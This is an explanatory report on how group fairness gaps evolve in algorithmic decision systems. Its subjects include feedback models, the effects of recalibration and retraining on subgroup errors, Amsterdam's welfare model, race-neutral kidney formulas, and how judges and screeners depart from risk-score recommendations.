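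On average the groups become equal, each with a share αp of high types. With places for 30% of people and a 90% success rate, that is 27%. Once the total number of high types has settled, the equations imply that each generation multiplies the expected gap between the groups by

p(1 − α)/(1 − αp)

With these numbers the multiplier is 0.86, so a lead halves in about five generations, or more than a century. If p were 99%, this would take about 48 generations. A more effective college therefore preserves past inequality for longer.

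Chance also keeps creating new gaps, especially in small groups competing for few places. In a typical simulation of 100 generations, with places for 10% of people and about ten people in each group, nearly all the high types came from one group at some point. With 100 people in each group, the largest gap was still about half as big. Chance matters little in national university admissions because so many people are involved, but it can matter more in promotions within a firm or a fellowship with a handful of winners.

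These gaps fade unless the leading group gains a further advantage. Pokharel and colleagues add a small one: members of that group who miss college get an extra chance ε of becoming or remaining high types, perhaps through better-connected friends. With α = 30% and p = 90%, an extra chance of 3% is enough for the groups to settle at about 35% and 20% high types instead of 27% each. At or above a threshold of

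ε = 2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α)

which is 15% here, the trailing group ends up with no high types and no college places.

The researchers then replaced the two types with a continuous measure of ability and simulated 500 generations of 500 people per group. Without a network advantage, each group got about half the places. With an average advantage of 0.06, on a scale where college adds 1 on average, the advantaged group got about 60%. With an advantage of at least 0.24, it often got over 70%.

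This model provides a counterexample, which is enough to prove that fair selection does not guarantee lasting equality. It cannot show how much of any real gap has this cause, because nobody measured ε and the model leaves out forces that might bring the groups back together, such as a tendency for the children of exceptionally able parents to be closer to average. Pokharel and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold under such changes to the model, but they did not test the effect of adding this tendency.

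### Rules with more than one equilibrium

The people in the models described so far do not plan ahead. Economists had earlier studied workers who decide whether to train based on how they expect employers to treat them. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) showed that when workers decide this way, the same rule can lead to equality or to lasting inequality.

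In an invented example, employers see each worker's group and test result but not whether the worker is qualified. Qualified workers score high 40% of the time and medium 60%. Unqualified workers score medium 20% of the time and low 80%. Promoting a qualified worker earns the employer 1 unit, and promoting an unqualified one loses 2. Promoting medium scorers therefore avoids an expected loss only if at least 40% of their group is qualified.

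Workers become qualified by training. In each group, 10% of workers will train if it raises their chance of promotion by at least 25 percentage points. Another 10% need at least 35 points, and another 50% need at least 60. The rest never train.

If employers expect most workers in group B to be qualified, they promote medium and high scorers. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%, and 70% of the group trains. If employers expect few workers in group A to be qualified, they promote only high scorers. Training then raises the chance of promotion from 0 to 40%, and 20% of the group trains. Employers' beliefs about both groups are therefore correct, even though the groups began identical.

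Suppose a new rule requires equal promotion rates, and A is a tenth of the workforce.

| Outcome | Qualified in A | Qualified in B | Promoted in A | Promoted in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20% | 70% | 8% | 76% |
| Equal promotion, benign | 70% | 70% | 76% | 76% |
| Equal promotion, patronising | 10% | 70% | 76% | 76% |

*Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) uses the labels "benign" and "patronising" for the two equilibria. In the benign equilibrium, employers hold both groups to the same standard, 70% of group A trains, and the stereotype disappears. In the patronising equilibrium, employers still expect little of group A and meet the rule by promoting two-thirds of its low scorers. An unqualified worker in group A has a 73% chance of promotion, so training raises that chance by only 27 percentage points and fewer people train than before.

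An assessor who looked only at promotion rates at one point in time could not tell these equilibria apart. Equal opportunity also holds in both, since employers promote every qualified worker. The assessor would have to look at false-positive rates, which in the patronising case are 73% for A and 20% for B, or at how many workers in each group train.

Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancement would be more reliable than requiring employers to promote them. Hu and Chen (2018) proposed a temporary intervention instead. Hu and colleagues describe their model as dividing the labour market into temporary and permanent jobs and tracking workers' reputations, with the aim of keeping the groups equal in the long run.

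### Short-term gaps for long-term equality

A policy can sometimes close a long-term gap faster by treating the groups differently at first. In the credit-record example, suppose the lender approves 50% of applicants with poor records in A but 10% of those in B. After two years, 59% of A and 60% of B have good records. If the lender approved 10% in both groups, the gap would still be 28 points, and if it approved 50% in both, the gap would be 14 points. But for those two years, an applicant from A with a poor record would be five times as likely to be approved as an otherwise identical applicant from B.

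Hu and colleagues reject this trade-off. They argue that short-term fairness must hold throughout, even while an algorithm is still learning, because the law may require equal treatment or results at each decision, as US employment law does. Their method imposes a short-term fairness criterion at every step and also moves the groups' feature distributions closer together.

Rateike and colleagues choose a fair long-run state, then search for a fixed policy that leads to it from any starting point. They tested this on American credit scores for Black and white borrowers, with assumed rules for how loans change scores. Their policy reached its equal opportunity target and made only slightly less profit than an unconstrained lender. They acknowledge that groups may face unfair gaps before the system reaches the chosen state, and that this could damage public trust.

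*Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* argues on philosophical grounds that a policy should be judged by the path towards justice as well as by a fixed target state. This seems right for lending, since the people refused loans in the early years may not be the ones who benefit later.

Accepting an early gap in return for later equality also depends on an uncertain forecast, because the gap is immediate but the equality occurs only if people respond as the model assumes. In one of Rateike and colleagues' simulations, a policy designed to maximise borrowers' ability to repay had a smaller equal-opportunity gap than the policy designed for equal opportunity during about the first 40 steps. The first policy's gap then became very large, so an assessor who stopped at step 30 would have chosen the wrong policy.

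### Can simulations be trusted?

The main objection to all these studies is that the researchers assumed the transition rules instead of measuring them. Eutopia uses real census records for the starting population, but Palit and colleagues chose how strongly past approvals encourage new applications. Zhang and colleagues likewise combined real data with simulated responses. Real starting data can make a simulation look more realistic than it is, since the long-run result may depend entirely on the assumed rules.

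Palit and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse. Ordinary credit datasets record the results of one approval rule at one time, so they can't show how people would respond to other rules. A live experiment could, but measuring long-term harm would mean using rules that the researchers expect to hurt a protected group, which Palit and colleagues consider unethical and incompatible with fair-lending law.

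This is a good argument against harmful experiments, but it does not make an assumed rule more accurate. Researchers can also get evidence in other ways. Jabri measured the effects of patrols by using a change the police had already made to their software, and Zezulka and Genin estimated the effects of job programmes from old unemployment records. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) induced discrimination in laboratory labour markets, then paid firms to hire the workers it affected. The subsidies almost eliminated discrimination while firms received them. Laboratory volunteers risk little, but they may not respond as people do when their careers are at stake.

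Rateike and colleagues note that transition rules can be estimated from data that follow people over time, but few such datasets exist for fairness research. They warn that relying on experts' assumptions instead can produce confirmation bias. Yining She and colleagues argue that a simulation can be useful without being accurate, because researchers can use it to identify which uncertain assumptions are worth measuring. This is reasonable as long as the range of values tested for each assumption includes the true value.

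An institution can also check a simulation against its own first results. In the credit-record example, the 50% policy should raise the share of good records in A from 30% to 48% after one year. If the lender finds 41%, and borrowers with good records repaid as expected, then those with poor records repaid only 40% of the time. The lender would then know after one year that, if that rate persists, A will approach 67% good records rather than 75%, and the gap with B will not close by itself.

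## What retraining and correction do to group gaps

When a model's predictions stop matching what happens to people, its owner can update it. Updates differ in which part of the system they change:

- Recalibration adjusts the scores and leaves the underlying model alone. The simplest kind, intercept correction, moves everyone's score in the same direction. Linear recalibration can also spread the scores out or squeeze them together, and flexible recalibration can adjust high and low scores differently.
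- Retraining fits the model again, using all past data, only recent data or a sample.
- Reweighting retrains the model with some past cases counting more than others.
- A new threshold changes who is selected but leaves the scores alone.
- Changed inputs add, remove or redefine the information that the model uses.

Recalibration usually keeps people in the same order of risk, so if the threshold stays fixed, recalibrating has the same effect on decisions as changing the threshold. It can't help a group whose members the model ranks inaccurately. Improving the ranking requires retraining or better inputs.

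### Why a general correction favours the larger group

Suppose a hospital's model predicts an average readmission risk of 10% for both men and women, and nine in ten patients are men. Care for men then improves, and their risk falls to 8%. The hospital corrects the model by lowering everyone's predicted risk until the average matches the new overall rate of 8.2%.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Actual risk | 8% | 10% |
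| Predicted risk before the update | 10% | 10% |
| Predicted risk after the update | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Error before | 2 points too high | None |
| Error after | 0.2 points too high | 1.8 points too low |

The average size of the error across all patients falls from 1.8 points to 0.36, so the hospital would count the update as a success. But the predictions for women were correct before and are now too low. When two groups' errors differ, a uniform correction leaves each group with

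remaining error = difference between the groups' errors × the other group's share of the population

Because women make up a tenth of the patients, they are left with nine-tenths of the 2-point difference. If the risk had fallen only among women, the hospital would have lowered its predictions by 0.2 points, and women would still have had an error of 1.8 points. If the risk had fallen to 8% in both groups, the update would have corrected the predictions for both.

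Full retraining has the same tendency when it minimises average error. A retrained model can learn a separate pattern for women if its inputs distinguish them from men, but it has only a tenth of the data to learn that pattern from.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, compared frozen and updated versions of the same models, using records of 1.74 million operations on US veterans from 2013 to 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 data to predict whether a patient would die, develop pneumonia or have an unplanned readmission within 30 days of surgery. They tested both versions of each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

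All the updates were recalibrations. Software tracked how well the predicted risks matched outcomes across all patients. When the match worsened, a statistical test determined whether to keep the current model or apply one of the three kinds of recalibration, with a preference for small changes. The mortality model received two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. Neither the trigger nor the choice of update took race or sex into account.

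The main results concern accuracy (the share of patients the model placed on the correct side of its threshold) and calibration error (the average difference between predicted risk and observed frequency).

| Measure | Groups | Gap in the frozen model | Effect of updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy | Black and white | Stable | Little change |
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Black and white | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
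| Readmission, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | Returned close to its original size |
| Mortality, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Pneumonia, calibration error | Women and men | Narrowed | Stayed stable, ending larger than in the frozen model |

Calibration gaps between Black and white patients were mostly stable for all three outcomes, with or without updates, although they grew for pneumonia and readmission in 2023.

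Accuracy was initially 9 to 12.5 percentage points higher for women than for men, so the widening gaps by sex disadvantaged men. But only about 2% of patients developed pneumonia, so accuracy in the pneumonia model mostly reflects how many patients without pneumonia it wrongly flagged. Among patients who did develop pneumonia, the share the model initially flagged was about 18 points lower for women than for men. A hospital that relied on accuracy would have concluded that the model worked better for women, although it missed a larger share of the women who became ill.

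The pneumonia model was initially 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Its accuracy then fell faster for Black patients, apparently until it was less accurate for them than for white patients. Recalibration improved the predictions for both groups but did not remove this new gap, as would be expected if it corrected only the part of the error that both groups shared.

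The pneumonia results also show that two measures of the gap between men and women can move in opposite directions. In the frozen model, the accuracy gap grew while the calibration gap shrank. The calibration gap shrank because predictions for men got worse and predictions for women stayed about the same. Updating repaired the predictions for men, which kept the calibration gap from closing. An assessor who looked only at the calibration gap would have preferred the frozen model, even though its predictions were worse for men and no better for women.

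Davis and colleagues found no significant difference between the frozen and updated pneumonia models in how the accuracy gap by sex changed over time (P values of 0.73 to 0.75). This result doesn't support the statement in their discussion that updating reduced some of the gap's growth.

Updating can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so a frozen model would tend to overestimate risk and flag too many patients. The frozen model's accuracy did fall, while its true-positive rate rose. Updating restored accuracy but pushed the true-positive rate below its original level, so the updated model missed a larger share of the patients who would return to hospital. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much a missed patient matters compared with a false alarm.

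Even in such a large dataset, the quarterly figures for women rest on few cases. An average quarter included about 3,700 operations on women, and fewer than 90 of those patients developed pneumonia. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons, though they used a stricter threshold for significance than usual. They built the models for the study, so the predictions did not affect anyone's treatment, and the results do not include the effects of feedback loops. They never retrained a model from scratch, so their findings apply only to recalibration.

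### Recent data or all the data

An institution that retrains its model must decide which data to use. Recent cases should resemble future cases more closely than older ones do, but there are fewer of them. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared the options using four datasets on 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which patients would have more than three severe episodes of high blood sugar in a week.

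They split each dataset into six chronological batches, with each patient in only one batch. At each stage they kept the first model or retrained it on the latest batch, on all past batches, or on a random sample of past cases about as large as an average batch. The table gives the average gap in true-positive rates, in percentage points.

| Groups compared | No retraining | Latest batch | Random sample of past data | All past data |
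|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Older and younger | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Higher and lower caregiver education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Higher and lower household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Retraining on the latest batch did not consistently amplify disparities in the averages that Bilionis and colleagues report, although they conclude that it did. It produced the smallest gap between girls and boys, and it produced a larger gap than no retraining only for age. In the other three comparisons, its gaps were larger than those of the two methods that used the whole history.

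Using the random sample worked about as well as using all the data, although the sample contained no more cases than an average batch. This suggests that the range of dates the data covers may matter more for group gaps than the amount of data. The evidence is weak, because a batch contained only about 20 patients on average, and measuring each gap means splitting those patients into two groups.

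An update can also change individual predictions without changing a gap. Suppose a model flags 100 women and 100 men, and an update replaces half of those women with other women but flags the same men. The selection rates stay the same, but women get much less consistent treatment. Bilionis and colleagues found that up to 7% of predictions changed from one version to the next. Among patients from lower-income households, 5.4% had more than a fifth of their predictions change, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households. Girls also had slightly less stable predictions than boys. These differences are small for a study of this size, but ordinary fairness measures would not detect them.

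### Amsterdam's attempt to remove a gap

Unlike Davis and colleagues' updates, Amsterdam's update to its welfare model, Smart Check, was designed to change group gaps. The first version was biased against people of non-Western nationality, presumably through inputs correlated with nationality, since nationality itself was not an input.

Amsterdam had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's data scientists reweighted these cases. Suppose the training data contained 1,000 people from each group, and caseworkers had judged 600 non-Western files and 400 Western files worth investigating. A common form of reweighting weights the cases so that the share judged worth investigating is the same in both groups.

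| Training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, worth investigating | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |

A model trained on the weighted cases is less likely to treat the features of non-Western applicants as signs of a problem. Amsterdam weighted its cases this way, and the gap nearly disappeared on the test data. But the city corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants even before the correction, and that this gap widened afterward. The city had not checked for it.

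In the 2023 pilot, the corrected model scored nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reversed, now disadvantaging women and Dutch nationals. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

The published data cannot separate the possible causes. The applicants and threshold changed, as described earlier. The reweighting may also have overcorrected for the new applicants, whose features could have been related to nationality differently. The method of judging outcomes also changed. In the first test, experts re-examined files without consequences for the applicants, while the pilot involved real investigations.

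Chance could also explain the gap, at least between women and men. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be a difference of 4.4 percentage points, only slightly more than the 95% margin of error of about 4.1 points.

The city could have narrowed down the causes by also scoring the pilot applications with the original model and having the same investigators check everyone flagged by either version. If the original model had still been harsher on non-Dutch applicants, the reweighting would have been the likely cause of the reversal. If the original model, like the reweighted one, had been harsher on Dutch applicants, a change in the applicants or in the investigators' judgements would have been the more likely cause.

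The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot instead and later told the council that such a biased algorithm would have been hard to justify. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, who, according to its own earlier analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city could not tell whether the model or the caseworkers were less biased, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

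### Removing race from a kidney formula

The best evidence of how an update affects people comes from a change to a medical formula. Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), two widely used formulas multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159 or 1.210 because studies had found higher creatinine levels in Black people. The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier.

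In the United States, patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis. If a Black patient's estimate is 18 without the multiplier, a multiplier of 1.159 raises it to 20.9, so the patient does not qualify until the unadjusted estimate falls to about 17.3. If the patient's kidney function declined by 2 units a year, the multiplier would delay the start of their waiting time by about 16 months compared with someone of another race.

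*Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes two changes made by the national transplant network, OPTN. From July 2022, OPTN barred transplant programmes from using race-based estimates for the waiting list. This helped people who had yet to qualify but did not restore the waiting time others had already lost. From January 2023, OPTN therefore required programmes to review their lists and request extra waiting time for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral formula.

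Khazanchi and colleagues studied this second change, as HCPLive reports. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. That is a large gain, since the usual wait is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% interval 3.5 to 7.0), while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Both groups' rates then declined by the same amount each month, so the relative gain did not fade during the study.

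This is good evidence for the waiting-time correction, because the other candidates provide a comparison. It is weaker evidence for the new formula, which took effect about halfway through the study's one-year "before" period.

*2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the two years before July 2022 with the two years after, a period that includes both changes. Transplants to Black patients rose by 18%, from 13,993 to 16,488, and their share of all transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Transplants to white patients also rose, by 4%.

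Other trends make the policy's effect harder to isolate. A Black candidate's chance of receiving a deceased-donor kidney within a year of joining the waiting list rose by 3.2 percentage points, to 26.9%. The chance for Asian candidates rose by about as much, although the waiting-time correction did not apply to them. Death rates on the list fell for every racial group, so Li warns that the policy may not explain the decline among Black candidates.

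The one-year measure could also mislead an assessor because it starts when a person joins the list. The race-based formula did much of its harm before then, by delaying referral and qualification, and a measure of fairness has to cover the stage at which people are harmed. Before either change, Black candidates already had a higher chance of a transplant within a year of listing than white candidates (23.7% against 20.6%), so on this measure the policies widened a gap in favour of Black candidates.

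The correction also missed many of the people it was meant for. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. By April 2024, 109 had been credited with extra waiting time, while 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Patients whose available blood tests came from dialysis were less likely to benefit. People who first saw a kidney specialist late, perhaps partly because of the old formula, may therefore be the least able to prove how much waiting time they lost to it.

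OPTN (2025) has since tightened the rules with a policy notice that gave programmes until September 2026 to tell candidates registered since January 2024 the outcome of any request for extra time. Khazanchi's team wants further work on differences between transplant centres, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*.

The choice of replacement formula also affects group gaps. Some race-neutral formulas use creatinine alone, while others add cystatin C, another substance in the blood. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* describes research in which the combined formula still left racial differences in the waiting time people could accumulate before dialysis. The creatinine-only formula seemed to reduce those differences most, though the researchers wanted confirmation in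 other groups of patients.

### What a fairer update rule would need

Davis and colleagues call for update methods that protect each group's performance but do not specify one. Their results and the other cases suggest several requirements for such a method.

The rule would have to check for errors in each group separately, because an overall average can hide a large change in a small group, as it did for the lender whose total approval rate barely moved.

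An institution would also have to match the update to the cause of the error. A general recalibration works well when all groups have the same error. When only one group's risk has changed, it could correct that group's predictions alone. In the hospital example, this would remove the error for men and leave the predictions for women correct. If the model lacks information that matters for one group, the hospital needs better inputs.

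Separate corrections for each group can also cause harm. The multiplier in the kidney formulas was a correction for Black patients based on average creatinine levels, and it delayed treatment for those who did not fit the average. An institution that adjusts scores by group therefore has to check the adjustment against an independent measure of need. Some laws also restrict the use of group membership in decisions.

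Before release, the institution should run the frozen model and each proposed update on the same recent cases. To catch levelling down, it should examine every group's results as well as the gap, as Ceross and Zhu recommend. It could reject any update that raises a group's error by more than a set margin, then choose the remaining update with the smallest gap. It would have to choose the measure and the margin in advance, because which version looks best can depend on the measure, as it did with the pneumonia model.

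Such a rule is hard to apply to small groups. To estimate a 10% readmission risk among women to within 1.8 percentage points, the hospital would need outcomes for about 1,070 women, and so about 10,700 patients in all. It could pool several quarters, but would then notice problems later, or it could collect extra data on women. If it retrained on the latest quarter alone, it might have too few women to improve predictions for them or to detect that retraining had made those predictions worse.

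Finally, the rule should cover people whom the earlier version disadvantaged. A better model changes future scores but does not restore a lost place on a waiting list or undo the effects of a refused loan. To repair such harm, an institution needs to keep the old scores, the inputs behind them and the decisions that followed. In the kidney case, missing records were the most common reason that eligible patients at the transplant centre got no waiting time back.

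## Changes in how staff use a score

The gap between two groups can change when staff start to use the score differently, even if the model and the people it scores stay the same. In most courts and public agencies, a score only advises an official, who can follow it, override it or ignore it. In Harris County, Texas, for example, a federal judge found that local judges had departed from the pretrial office's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* (2020). Officials' habits change as they gain experience with a tool, as colleagues leave and as managers or lawmakers issue new rules.

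### Splitting a gap into recommendations and departures

Suppose a court's risk tool recommends release for 70% of defendants in both group A and group B. In the first year, judges override its recommendations equally often for each group. Then several judges retire, and their replacements are more cautious about releasing defendants from group A.

| Per 1,000 defendants | A, year one | B, year one | A, year two | B, year two |
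|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Detained against the recommendation | 70 | 70 | 210 | 70 |
| Released against the recommendation | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Released in total | 690 | 690 | 520 | 690 |

An audit of the tool would find no gap in either year, yet by year two the court releases 69% of B and 52% of A. The gap splits into two parts:

gap in decisions = gap in recommendations + gap in net departures

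A group's net departures are the percentage of the whole group released against the recommendation minus the percentage detained against the recommendation. In year two, net departures are −18% for A and −1% for B, so they account for all 17 points.

When a tool's recommendations differ between groups, staff can narrow the gap in decisions without correcting any bias. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60% of group B and 40% of group A, and judges reverse a quarter of all recommendations at random. They then release 55% of B and 45% of A, which halves the gap. If they reversed half of the recommendations at random, they would release 50% of each group, the same result as deciding by coin toss. An assessor should therefore also compare how often staff depart from the same recommendation in each group.

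### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky changed its advice to judges while its scoring formula stayed the same. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the formula, which the state used from March 2011 to July 2013. It added up points for 12 questions, such as whether the defendant had missed court before. Judges learned only whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without requiring money bail. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail for either group, and it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

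*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) analysed 142,089 cases from before and after the law, using high-risk defendants as the comparison group. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31.2% of white defendants and 29.8% of Black defendants. The recommendation raised this rate by 17.5 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk white defendants, but by 9.4 points for Black defendants in the same categories.

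After the law, the racial gap across all cases was 9.3 points. Even if judges had followed the recommendations exactly, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because more Black defendants had high-risk scores. Judges' departures from the recommendations account for the other 6 points, almost two-thirds of the gap. Black defendants also did worse than white defendants with identical scores, so the mix of scores cannot explain those 6 points.

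Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. When Albright's model allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose caseloads had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded about 4 points less. A judge could treat Black and white defendants alike while the statewide gap widened, because Black defendants more often appeared before judges who ignored the recommendation. An assessor who checked each courtroom separately would therefore miss most of the racial difference.

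Albright suggests that a recommendation protects elected judges from blame if someone they release commits a crime, and that judges in racially mixed counties may feel less protected. The data fit this explanation but don't test it directly, and the study cannot show which bail decisions were right. In the 2025 version, Albright estimates that judges were using the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law, and attributes a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions near the cutoff to the recommendations themselves. The earlier draft put that rise at 50%. The new version has no section on race, so the racial results come from the 2024 draft.

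Megan Stevenson, a law professor, followed the same reform for longer. In a 2018 study, she found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, as The Intercept (2020) reports. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac write that releases rose by 4 points, whereas full adherence would have raised them by 37.

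Stevenson's study tracks statewide trends without a comparison group, so other events may explain some of the decline. Kentucky also stopped using the 2011 formula in July 2013, so the later figures reflect both a change in habits and a change of tool. The timing also matters for group gaps, because if the judges who had responded most to the law also reverted most, the racial gap would have narrowed again without any Black defendant being better off.

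Withdrawing a recommendation can have an equally large effect. Albright cites Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

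In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) find that judges departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. For example, a judge may consider youth a reason for leniency even though young people are more likely to reoffend. If defendants in one racial group tend to be younger, this leniency could widen or narrow a racial gap even when judges apply it identically to everyone.

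According to Albright, the Virginia study also shows that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. Sentencing records can reveal such a pattern, but they can't show whether it reflects a legitimate aim or prejudice unless judges record their reasons.

### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score since August 2016 to help screeners decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years. For most reports, the screener sees the score and decides freely. When the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report.

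*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers 79,725 reports made between January 2010 and September 2019. Before staff had a scoring tool, they were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than those involving white children. This gap fell by 3.3 points once they had the tool. Among reports with the same score and similar characteristics, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points.

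The gap dropped sharply in the year the county introduced the tool, then rebounded, a change the average doesn't show. Among high-risk reports, it fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds, and stayed lower. Staff needed permission to override the default in most of these cases, and that rule may have preserved an effect that faded elsewhere. Staff habits may not explain the whole rebound, because the county also updated the model in November 2018 and January 2019.

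Differences between individual screeners shrank as well. Among 29 screeners who handled at least 20 reports both before and after the change, fewer had very large racial gaps afterwards.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted missed cases, in which staff closed a report and a court removed a child within six months. These fell from 15.0 to 11.7 per 1,000 reports for white children and from 30.2 to 27.0 for Black children, so the gap stayed at about 15 per 1,000. Removal is an imperfect measure of harm, since the officials who decide on it may be biased too.

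The screening results depend on the assumption that investigation rates for Black and white children would otherwise have moved in parallel. The researchers had a better comparison for removals, because the law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, whatever the score. Relative to those reports, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and still work with the county.

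Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that if the county had followed the tool automatically, the racial disparity would have been larger than it was when staff used the tool. Their summary for GroupLens, a research lab (2022), describes a worker who checked parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a ten-year-old prison term irrelevant.

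Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues' comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without human supervision. The objection is sound if the question is whether introducing the tool helped. But an assessor needs the comparison to predict what will happen if staff come to trust the score more. As staff depart from the tool less often, the racial gap should move towards the one the tool would produce alone.

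The two findings are compatible because one compares staff using the tool with staff before it was introduced, while the other compares staff using the tool with the tool alone. Together they suggest that decisions were less unequal when staff used the tool than when either staff or the tool decided alone. Some of the reduction that Cheng and colleagues found could still have come from staff overriding the tool in ways unrelated to race, as in the example of judges who reverse a quarter of recommendations at random.

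### Whether departures correct bias or add it

Staff sometimes have information that the model does not use. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research on a period when a technical fault caused Allegheny's system to display some incorrect scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, so they were using other information to catch errors. They also cite a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, in which some child protection workers could see a risk score and others could not. Access to the score reduced child injuries that led to hospital treatment and racial disparities in contact with the agency. The results suggested that seeing the score let workers concentrate on other details of the allegation. But only 4% of the children involved with that agency were Black, which limits what the trial can show about race.

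The Kentucky results support the opposite view. Before the recommendation was introduced, judges treated Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores about equally. They then responded to it differently for the two groups, which opened a gap of about 10 points. Allegheny's screeners, however, treated children with similar risk differently even before they had a score. Neither human judgement nor following a tool is reliably fairer, because the result depends on the tool's errors, the staff's errors and whether they coincide.

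Later outcomes can help distinguish a correction from a new bias. If a tool overstates the risk for Black families and staff correct for this by closing some of their reports against its recommendation, harm should be less common in those families than their scores predict. If harm is as common as predicted, staff are overlooking real danger. The test works best when staff are more lenient than the tool recommends. When a judge detains someone the tool recommended releasing, no one can observe whether that person would have stayed out of trouble (the selective labels problem). McKay points out that officials' mistakes are likewise visible to others only after lenient decisions, which may push officials towards harsher ones.

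### What an institution must record

Many institutions cannot even separate a score's recommendations from staff departures. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a campaign against pretrial risk tools, interviewed officials in places that used them. None could link the tool to a smaller racial disparity, and many did not collect or could not provide data on the race of people in their jails. Before Allegheny County introduced its score, it could not tell whether a screener had looked at a family's records.

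For each case, besides the person's group, an assessor needs at least four items:

- **The recommendation as staff saw it**, including any score or risk level displayed. A score recalculated later will not reveal a display fault like Allegheny's.
- **The decision**, with its date and a code for the person who made it. Without the code, an assessor could not have discovered that Kentucky's gap arose mostly between judges.
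- **The reason for any departure**, entered when the decision is made.
- **The later outcome**, such as a missed court date or a new report of neglect, recorded for everyone for whom it can be observed.

The log of system updates should include any change to the rules on overrides. Otherwise an assessor could mistake the effect of a new approval rule for a change in staff attitudes.

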